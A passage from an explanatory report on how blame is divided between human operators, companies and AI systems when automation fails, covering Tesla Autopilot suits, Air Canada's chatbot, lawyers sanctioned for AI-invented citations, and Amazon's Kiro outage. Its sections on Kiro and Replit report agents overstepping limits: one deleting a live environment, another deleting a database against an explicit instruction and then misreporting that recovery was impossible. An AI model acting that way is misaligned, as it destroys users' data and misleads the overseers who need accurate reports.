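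But the same record shows how much Tesla controlled. Its manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee turn it on along a two-lane country road. Tesla recorded his misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

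The plaintiffs said that the car's design was defective in three ways:

- Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, a restriction called geofencing.
- The car checked for a hand on the wheel and did not use a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention.
- The emergency braking did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane.

They also said that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. According to Fortune (2025), they claimed that Autopilot had detected the SUV and should have alerted McGee. Fortune adds that Tesla recalled 2.3 million cars in 2023 over Autopilot's failure to sufficiently alert inattentive drivers.

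In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the full compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share. CarComplaints, a website for car owners, gives Tesla's exact payments in *Benavides v. Tesla*, and the full amounts follow from them:

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
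| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed, but not the punitive damages, because those are meant to punish and the jury imposed them on Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so this judgment does not require anyone to pay the remaining $86 million in compensation. Under comparative fault, every percentage point of blame that a company can shift to the operator saves it money, about $1.3 million in this case.

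It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver whom the jury found 67 per cent responsible would have collected nothing, so if the driver had been the victim, Tesla could have owed nothing even with the same finding about the defects.

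McGee had effective control, took most of the blame because he deserved it, and did not shield Tesla, so he was not a moral crumple zone. The verdict is more important as evidence that a jury can find an operator seriously at fault without excusing the company. The criminal process in Arizona did not divide blame between operator and company in this way.

### The appeal in Benavides

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

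Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that no other car would have stopped when its driver was telling it to go. It added that the missing features were not standard in 2019 and that the plaintiffs' experts were guessing when they testified that those features would have changed McGee's behaviour. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with other business groups to support the appeal, adds that a car that braked for objects outside its lane might also brake for imaginary ones and be hit from behind.

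The argument about guesswork is fairly strong for geofencing. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The argument is weaker for driver monitoring, because Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts in three months and could have locked him out.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise and supports Tesla, argues against the punitive damages on separate grounds. It says Florida law does not allow them against a carmaker that followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risks and was less at fault than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in 2025.

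If the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, the driver's share of the blame could again help Tesla by lowering the cap on them. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla wants the court to triple only the $42.57 million in compensation it owes after subtracting McGee's share, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. If the court tripled the full $129 million in compensation, the cap would be $387 million and the $200 million award would stand. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, which would reduce its total to about $85 million.

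Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also supported Tesla, asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap.

The plaintiffs respond that Tesla put a defective system on public roads before it was safe and has never accepted any responsibility. Their evidence included Tesla's descriptions of Autopilot. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla said in a video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw the video, but the statement is close to an admission of Elish's suspicion that the human is sometimes there mainly to take responsibility. When Judge Bloom allowed the case to go to trial, she wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life", according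 to the public radio station WYSU (2025).

The two sides also fought over missing crash data. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company over it in October 2025. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it, and the judge called the company's violations "willful" and "deliberate". Tesla had argued in August that the judge had already rejected the accusation of bad faith and that talk of a cover-up had prejudiced the jury. Whatever Tesla's motive, the dispute matters for overseers because companies usually keep the logs, and an operator or a victim may need outside help to show what the system did.

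The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending after filing its brief in July. Until the Eleventh Circuit rules, the verdict is one jury's decision and does not settle the law.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

Air Canada had no human to blame when the chatbot on its website misinformed a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

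In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

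Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following a link the chatbot gave him. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline therefore could not shift the blame to the software, or to the customer for failing to check the chatbot's answer.

The decision came from a small claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind other courts. The tribunal did not consider whether a software supplier should share the cost, and Air Canada gave it no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The case also involved a chatbot that only answered questions, whereas an agent might have issued the refund itself.

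If a clerk had approved every answer the chatbot gave, Air Canada would almost certainly still have had to pay Moffatt, but it could also have disciplined the clerk.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

When a lawyer files a document containing cases that an AI has invented, courts punish the person who signed it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. The signature is much like the nurse's click on "approve", except that the law defines what the signature means.

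The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline over an injured knee. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, which produced six court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without checking the cases. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but emphasized that the lawyers had stood by the invented cases after the airline and the court questioned them.

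Courts can also punish people for signing a filing that contains someone else's mistake. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawyer named Rudwin Ayala cited nine cases from an AI tool belonging to his firm, Morgan & Morgan, and eight of them did not exist. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case. The judge also fined two other lawyers $1,000 each because their signatures were on the filing, although neither had read it before Ayala filed it.

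OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not held responsible in *Mata*, but the judge was not deciding whether the tool was defective or its warnings adequate. Rule 11 covers lawyers, law firms and the parties to a case. A lawyer could in theory sue the tool's maker, but would have to explain why they had not looked up the cases.

That explanation would be difficult, so these lawyers are mostly not moral crumple zones. Anyone with access to a legal database can check within minutes whether a case exists. Lawyers can refuse to sign, they know the deadline in advance, and the invented case does no harm until they file it. They have every part of effective control that the nurse lacks when an agent sends two hundred orders an hour.

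If a firm gave a junior lawyer fifty AI-written filings to sign each day, the junior would have no time to check them, and a court that punished only the junior would be protecting the firm. Rule 11 partly addresses this by requiring a firm to share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. A court-appointed official went further in May 2025 in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case in which two firms filed a brief with false citations. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and declined to penalise the individual lawyers.

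### Who each kind of case can reach

Set side by side, these cases do not support a simple claim that the law protects companies or that it punishes operators:

| Case | Kind of proceeding | Result for the operator | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Criminal | Three years' probation | No charge |
| Air France 447 | Criminal | None, since the crew had died | €225,000 fine each for Airbus and Air France, under appeal |
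| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Civil | 67% of the fault, with a separate settlement | 33% of the fault and $242.57 million, under appeal |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Civil | No operator involved | C$650.88 plus interest and fees |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Professional sanction | Two lawyers share a $5,000 fine with their firm | OpenAI not a party |

Criminal law poses the greatest risk to individual operators, at least in the United States. A prosecutor can show a jury a video of a driver looking at a phone. A company's carelessness is usually spread over many decisions by many people, so it is harder to prove that any one decision caused a death. Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla ran a red light in California in 2019 with Autopilot on and killed two people. He also received probation, while Tesla faced no charge. France's corporate manslaughter law made it possible to convict the companies, but the conviction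 took two trials and led to a very small fine.

In civil cases the claimant usually wants money, so the company is the more attractive target. The operator's conduct still matters, since the company will use it to reduce its own share of the blame, as Tesla did. But an operator can be found at fault in a civil case without being financially ruined.

Professional sanctions focus on the individual because a court or licensing board has power over a licensed lawyer or nurse, but may have none over the software's maker. The financial penalties are often small, but a public reprimand or a lost licence can end a career. Professional discipline is therefore likely to create moral crumple zones, especially for licensed overseers who have less control than a lawyer checking citations.

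### Why famous cases do not give rates

These few cases show which outcomes are possible, but not how often operators or companies take the blame. Cases become famous because someone died, a large company lost or the facts were absurd, so they may not be typical of ordinary disputes.

Settlements distort the record further. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the terms are confidential and Tesla has usually settled such cases shortly before they reached a jury. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to continue. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether Tesla, the driver or both were to blame.

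The existing verdicts are split. In 2023, two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases, one of which involved a driver's death. Those verdicts attracted far less attention than the $243 million award against Tesla.

The cases that go to trial can give a misleading picture of how often a company is at fault. Suppose a company faces 100 lawsuits over supervised systems and is badly at fault in 40 of them. It settles 38 of those 40 and 50 of the other 60, leaving twelve for trial. If the juries all decide correctly, they will clear the company in ten of the twelve trials, or 83 per cent, although it was badly at fault in 40 per cent of the lawsuits. If the company instead settled its strongest cases and fought its weakest, the verdicts would make it seem at fault more often than it was.

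The public record is much fuller for lawyers sanctioned for citing invented cases than for overseers of AI agents. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations, and judges usually publish their sanctions orders, though nobody knows how many invented cases went unnoticed. Many overseers' mistakes will cost a company money without injuring anyone outside it, and if an overseer loses a job over a mistake and does not sue, there is no court judgment.

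## How have employers assigned blame when AI agents fail?

Few workplace failures of AI agents reach a court, so evidence on how employers handle them comes mainly from company statements, leaked documents and interviews. Employers' and vendors' responses have varied. Amazon attributed an outage involving its own coding agent to "user error" without naming the user. When an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database, Replit's chief executive apologised. A newspaper syndicate dropped a freelancer who had relied on an AI tool. The law usually protects employees from having to pay for such mistakes, but it does less to protect their jobs and reputations.

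### The Kiro outage

Amazon makes and sells a coding agent that its own engineers use, so it could have placed the blame for a failure in several places. Its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched the agent, Kiro, in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro was behind an outage the previous December. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup on which the software ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

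Amazon quickly published a rebuttal, saying the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of cloud computing permissions that a person or program can use. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error, not AI error" and claiming that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

The two accounts share more than the argument suggests. Both have an engineer using Kiro in December with unusually broad permissions, and both have an outage in a single service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. It affected one of Amazon's 39 regions, in mainland China. They differ on several other points:

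| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its public statement |
| Main cause | Engineers let the agent act without checks | A misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool |
| Approvals | Two people normally approve Kiro's changes, but nobody had to approve this one | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
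| Seriousness | 13 hours | "Brief" and "extremely limited", with no customer inquiries |
| Second outage | AI tools had disrupted another service in recent months | No second event affected AWS |

The approval process matters most in judging the engineer. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* explains that Amazon's systems treated Kiro as an extension of the person operating it. Kiro therefore had the engineer's permissions and could push the change through without the usual approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the outage. Two-person approval may therefore have been normal practice that someone with enough access could skip.

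Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. That statement corrects the location but doesn't establish what part an AI tool played. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* names Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant, as the tool involved in the second outage. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never released it, so outsiders cannot check either version.

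### Was it really "user error"?

Whether "user error" is a fair description depends largely on who configured the role, which Amazon did not say. It is fair if the engineer chose excessive permissions and then left Kiro to work alone. If another team assigned the role, the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could do. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" hints at this, although it does not identify who was surprised.

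Amazon has a fair point that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, partly supports it in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. She said that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review, with or without AI. But her argument puts the fault in the company's access rules, and those explain only why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it did. An ordinary tool deletes an environment when someone tells it to, whereas Kiro, if the Financial Times's sources are right, chose that solution itself.

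Amazon's managers had also encouraged engineers to use the tool, setting a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget. Skipped checks were a predictable result. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In it, 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer as saying that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

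Set against the three-part test for a moral crumple zone, the Kiro outage gives a mixed result:

1. **Limited control.** This is unproven. The engineer could probably have kept Kiro's authorisation prompts on, but may not have known about the extra permissions and could not have made peer review compulsory for everyone.
2. **Disproportionate blame.** Amazon publicly blamed a user but named nobody, and no disciplinary action has become public. The engineer may have had a difficult meeting with a manager, or none at all.
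3. **Shielding.** The evidence is strongest here. Amazon sells Kiro, and "user error, not AI error" protects the product's reputation. It also draws attention away from whoever decided that Kiro should inherit its operator's permissions.

Amazon shielded its product by blaming the outage on "user error", but no identifiable person can be shown to have taken too much of the blame. "Access-control failure at Amazon" would have been a fairer description, because it covers the engineer's possible carelessness without ruling out everyone else's. Amazon's own remedy supports this description, since mandatory peer review for access to live systems corrects a weakness in the company's rules.

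### The retail outages of March 2026

A month after the Kiro dispute, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on March 2 and 6.3 million in another on March 5, when shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours.

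Amazon's internal and public explanations differed. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reports that a document prepared for an operations meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI.

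Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when an AI tool supplied the advice. The engineer was following a recommendation, not supervising an agent, so the case is closer to the nurse's original chatbot than to the hospital's agent.

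But this statement shared the blame more widely than the one about Kiro had. The "user" was now a team, and Amazon accepted that its own systems had allowed "an engineering team user error" to do more damage than it should have. Someone had also left the wiki out of date. The sentence deleted from an internal document shows that somebody at Amazon had considered AI part of the problem, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the other outages, since an early draft can be wrong.

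### What Amazon changed

After the March outages, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of its most important retail systems. Canadian Occupational Safety reports that engineers had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks, which Treadwell called "controlled friction". The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied having any such rule (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

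The distinction matters because a sign-off rule would have created a new group of overseers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI generated code* describes senior engineers as becoming quality filters for machine-written code. Under such a rule, a senior engineer who approved a faulty change would have been easy to blame for it.

By June, Amazon's security leadership was arguing against relying on approvals at all. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions soon do it badly, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes his alternative, "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, narrow permissions and automated limits, and a person remains responsible for what it does. Brandwine said that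 if his agent wrote a script that caused an outage, "that's still my responsibility".

This is a reasonable rule for someone in his position, who can decide what an agent may do and whether to use it. It is harsher on a junior engineer who has to use the company's agent and settings, but the separate identity would help that engineer, because a log entry reading "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" is fairer than "Eric did this". It also reverses the arrangement that reportedly let Kiro act as its operator in December. Hembree points out that Amazon benefits commercially from fewer human checks, because customers can run many more agents.

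Each person is also answering for more work. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) profiles the Kiro team, where an AWS director says agents are shifting engineers' attention towards planning and design before the work starts. If one engineer is responsible for fifty agents, they will answer for many actions they never saw.

Some of Amazon's agents have much less freedom than Kiro had in December. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the Kiro team. Nearly 97 per cent of its actions only read information, and the team can require a check before the rest. During one incident in the middle of the night, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do. An engineer who gets one well-supported recommendation has a real decision to make,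 and can more fairly be blamed for deciding badly.

Amazon also revised its guidelines for software engineers in October 2026. In the memo, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Amazon calls measures such as AI usage "deeply flawed" and says it prefers to judge people by long-term results. That should reduce the pressure to use agents just to meet a target, although Amazon also tells engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible. However, an engineer judged by results could act sensibly and still be held responsible for a bad result that an agent caused.

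### When the vendor apologises, or the user does

Replit's response in July 2025 was almost the opposite of Amazon's. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

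Lemkin had given a clear instruction, but he had little effective control because nothing in the software enforced it. He was not a moral crumple zone, because Replit took the blame. It probably helped that he was a paying customer with a large following who described the failure publicly as it happened. Replit needed to reassure other customers, and blaming him would have made that harder. An Amazon engineer would have had much more to lose by publicly disputing the phrase "user error".

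Alexey Grigorev, by contrast, blamed himself. He was using Claude Code to update a website when a small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to delete the live site, including a database with years of course material. Nolan reports that he recovered the data with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes. He had considerable control, since he owned the project and could have required approval for each action, so much of the blame was fairly his. One could still expect a vendor to make deleting a live database difficult.

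In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used an AI tool to research the list and had not checked the results. He was the list's author, not the overseer of an agent. He said the mistake was "on me 100 percent". King Features, the syndicate that had supplied the supplement to newspapers, ended its relationship with him, saying he had broken its AI policy.

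Buscaglia had as much control as the lawyers who filed invented citations, since anyone can check within minutes whether a novel exists. But he accepted all of the blame, which was more than he deserved. King Features sold the supplement without catching the errors, and the *Sun-Times* printed it without having its own editors review it, as the paper's owner later acknowledged. The newspaper was embarrassed and the syndicate lost some credibility, but only Buscaglia is known to have lost work over it.

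### Workers who have to defend the machine's decision

Workers can also become answerable for an AI system without anything dramatic going wrong. In a 2026 study, Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers who had regularly used AI at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. SmarterArticles describes the three roles that the AI systems played:

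- As an **assistant**, the system supported a professional, such as a doctor, who made the final decision.
- As an **arbiter**, it made the decision itself, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain the result to the customer.
- As a **manager**, it produced a schedule or allocation that people followed by default, and anyone who departed from it had to justify doing so.

Workers were in the weakest position when the system was an arbiter. They answered for decisions they had not made and often could not explain. One finance worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". Another pointed out that the system decides, but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer". Workers wanted explanations they could pass on to customers, and a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

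These workers fairly clearly meet the first condition for a moral crumple zone, because they had little control over the decision. It is less certain whether they meet the others. Explaining a refusal to an angry customer is unpleasant, but it is not the same as being blamed for a failure, and the customer may well understand that the bank made the rules. The researchers selected the 16 workers for contrast, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers also spoke only to workers, and the systems mostly supported or made single decisions, whereas agents act through a series of steps.

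Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić reached a similar result in a longer study, which followed AI use in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. According to SmarterArticles, they found that companies expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made. When workers could not keep learning from the people they explained the decisions to, having to explain tended to turn into pressure to accept the AI's answer. A loan officer in that position would gradually become a worse overseer while still looking responsible for every refused loan.

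Experts largely reject the idea that companies can blame the agent instead. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 of them whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Twenty-one agreed, five disagreed and three were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility. Amit Shah, who runs the software company Instalily.ai, called it "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

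Not everyone thought such language was harmful. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management thought companies should not treat agents as autonomous in high-stakes decisions, but that doing so might be fine elsewhere. The panel's answers are opinions about governance, not measurements of what happens to workers. They also don't settle who should take the blame, because a company can agree that its agent cannot take responsibility and then put all of it on the nearest employee. In its statement about Kiro, Amazon assigned no responsibility to the agent.

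### Who pays for the damage?

If the nurse approves a wrong order, the injured patient can recover money from the hospital through vicarious liability, but normally only if the nurse committed a legal wrong. The patient's lawyer may therefore spend much of the case proving that the nurse was careless, even though the lawyer only wants the hospital's money. The lawyer could avoid this by suing the hospital for its own bad planning, but that may be harder to prove.

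An employer held vicariously liable for an employee's mistake may still try to recover the money from the employee. In the 1957 English case *Lister v Romford Ice*, a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name and recovered the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or deliberate misconduct, but an overseer without further protection could face a similar claim.

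California gives employees that protection by statute. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to cover necessary expenses and losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs or following instructions. Employees cannot sign this right away, but it does not apply if they followed an instruction they believed to be unlawful at the time. A nurse sued by a patient over an honest mistake could therefore generally expect the hospital to cover the legal costs and any damages. But section 2865 makes employees liable to their employer for damage caused by a "culpable degree of negligence", so a nurse who knowingly muted every safety alert would have a weaker claim.

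German labour courts divide the loss according to how careless the employee was:

| The employee's fault | Who bears the employer's loss |
|---|---|
| Slight carelessness | The employer |
| Ordinary carelessness | Both, in shares that depend on the circumstances |
| Gross carelessness | Usually the employee, but courts may reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the employee's pay |
| Intent | The employee |

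The courts also consider how risky the work was, what the employee earned and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. The employer has to prove that the employee was at fault. These rules work fairly well for overseers. If a German hospital asked a nurse to check two hundred orders an hour, the nurse could argue that the hospital had created most of the risk, and a court could reduce or remove the nurse's share of the loss.

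The German rules apply only between employer and employee, so an injured patient can still sue the nurse for the full amount. The nurse can then demand that the hospital pay its share under those rules, but that right is worth little if the hospital is bankrupt. Freelancers such as Buscaglia generally fall outside both the Californian and the German protections, and may have signed contracts promising to cover the client's losses.

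An employee who pays no damages can still lose their job. Most American employers can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not forbid, and section 2802 does not replace the wages lost afterwards. German law protects most employees better against dismissal, but a worker who keeps their job can still lose a promotion or their colleagues' trust. Publicity can also do great damage to a worker's reputation. Amazon spared its engineer much of that damage by not naming them, whereas Buscaglia's name appeared in news reports around the world.

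## How have regulators assigned responsibility?

Regulators differ widely on whom to hold responsible, partly because each has power over different people. American aviation rules and British banking rules make a particular individual responsible. The US road safety agency treated drivers' inattention as a defect in Tesla's cars, and the European Commission is questioning two companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems.

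### The pilot in command

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" on how to operate it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). According to Angle of Attack's *Responsibility and Authority of the Pilot in Command*, a pilot facing an emergency that needs immediate action may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and has to explain this in writing only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. *Who's the Boss*, from the pilots' association AOPA, compares this power to that of ships' captains in the days of sail.

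Airline captains have "full control and authority" over their crew under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). But on domestic flights, the airline is responsible for operational control, and the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for planning and releasing the flight.

The FAA has punished pilots for failing to pay attention while the automation flew. In October 2009 the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past their destination, Minneapolis. They were discussing work schedules over their laptops and missed controllers' calls for more than an hour. The plane landed safely, but within a week the FAA revoked both pilots' licences for careless flying and ignoring controllers' instructions. The aircraft was working and the pilots only had to pay attention, so they had effective control throughout and the penalty did not make them a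 moral crumple zone.

The pilot's responsibility and power match less well when the aircraft misleads the crew. A captain can switch off the autopilot but cannot redesign it, and the pilots of Air France 447 could not have given themselves the training their airline had left out. Naming the pilot as the responsible party also influences where an inquiry begins. In *Pilot In Command* (2005), the aviation lawyer Greg Reigel notes that the pilot's actions are among the first things investigators look at after an accident.

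A hospital could easily copy the words "directly responsible" into its AI policy without giving nurses the authority that an aircraft captain has. A captain can refuse to take off, but a nurse probably cannot refuse to start a shift on the grounds that the hospital's agent is sending orders too quickly.

### Senior managers in British banks

British financial regulation assigns responsibility to named people much further removed from operating the system. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. By the time the commission reported in 2013, the regulator had fined only one former leader of HBOS, a bank that had nearly collapsed.

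The Senior Managers regime, which began in 2016, was the response. A bank must give each of its most senior executives a written statement of what they are responsible for, and a regulator must approve the person before they start. The regulator can then penalise a senior manager if it proves that:

1. the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened;
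3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

The version Parliament first passed required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator. The regulator therefore cannot penalize a manager for a bad outcome alone.

The regime's best-known technology case concerns TSB, a bank with about five million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved them to a new computer system, built and run by another company in the same banking group. The system malfunctioned and locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised this supplier properly,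 including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

Abarca's position was similar to that of an executive who buys an AI agent. He had not written the software, but he could demand evidence from the supplier and argue for a delay. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, nearly 600 times his fine, so blaming him did not shield the bank.

### Why name anyone?

The best argument for making a named individual responsible is that it changes behaviour before anything goes wrong. If ten managers share responsibility for an agent, each can reasonably assume that someone else has read the test results, whereas an executive named as responsible has a strong reason to read them. The risk of a personal fine also gives the executive a persuasive answer to a colleague who wants to launch next week. After a failure, the executive can't blame the technology team while the technology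 team blames the supplier.

Holding someone personally responsible works only if that person has the power to fix what worries them. If a hospital's agent acts five times as fast as one nurse can check, the hospital's director of operations could hire four more nurses, slow the agent down, pay the provider for a better alert or suspend the agent. Making the director personally responsible might well produce one of those changes. Making the nurse responsible would only worry the nurse, who has no budget and no say in the contract.

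An executive also has months to take reasonable steps and can write down the reasons for each decision, whereas a junior monitor may have only seconds to act. The British regime partly accounts for this difference by judging managers against what someone in their position could do. It also applies basic conduct rules to most junior bank staff, who must act with due skill, care and diligence. A bank employee who approved an agent's payments without checking them could therefore be held responsible for their own carelessness, but not for the bank's failure to run the agent safely.

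A weakness of this arrangement is that executives can appoint someone to watch the agent as an obvious way to show that they took reasonable steps. A regulator that accepted the appointment without asking how many actions the overseer had to check would encourage executives to use their subordinates as crumple zones.

### When inattention is a defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, took a very different approach to drivers using Tesla's Autopilot. It opened an investigation in August 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* gives three categories for the crashes that remained after NHTSA had set others aside:

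| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, the steering function | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

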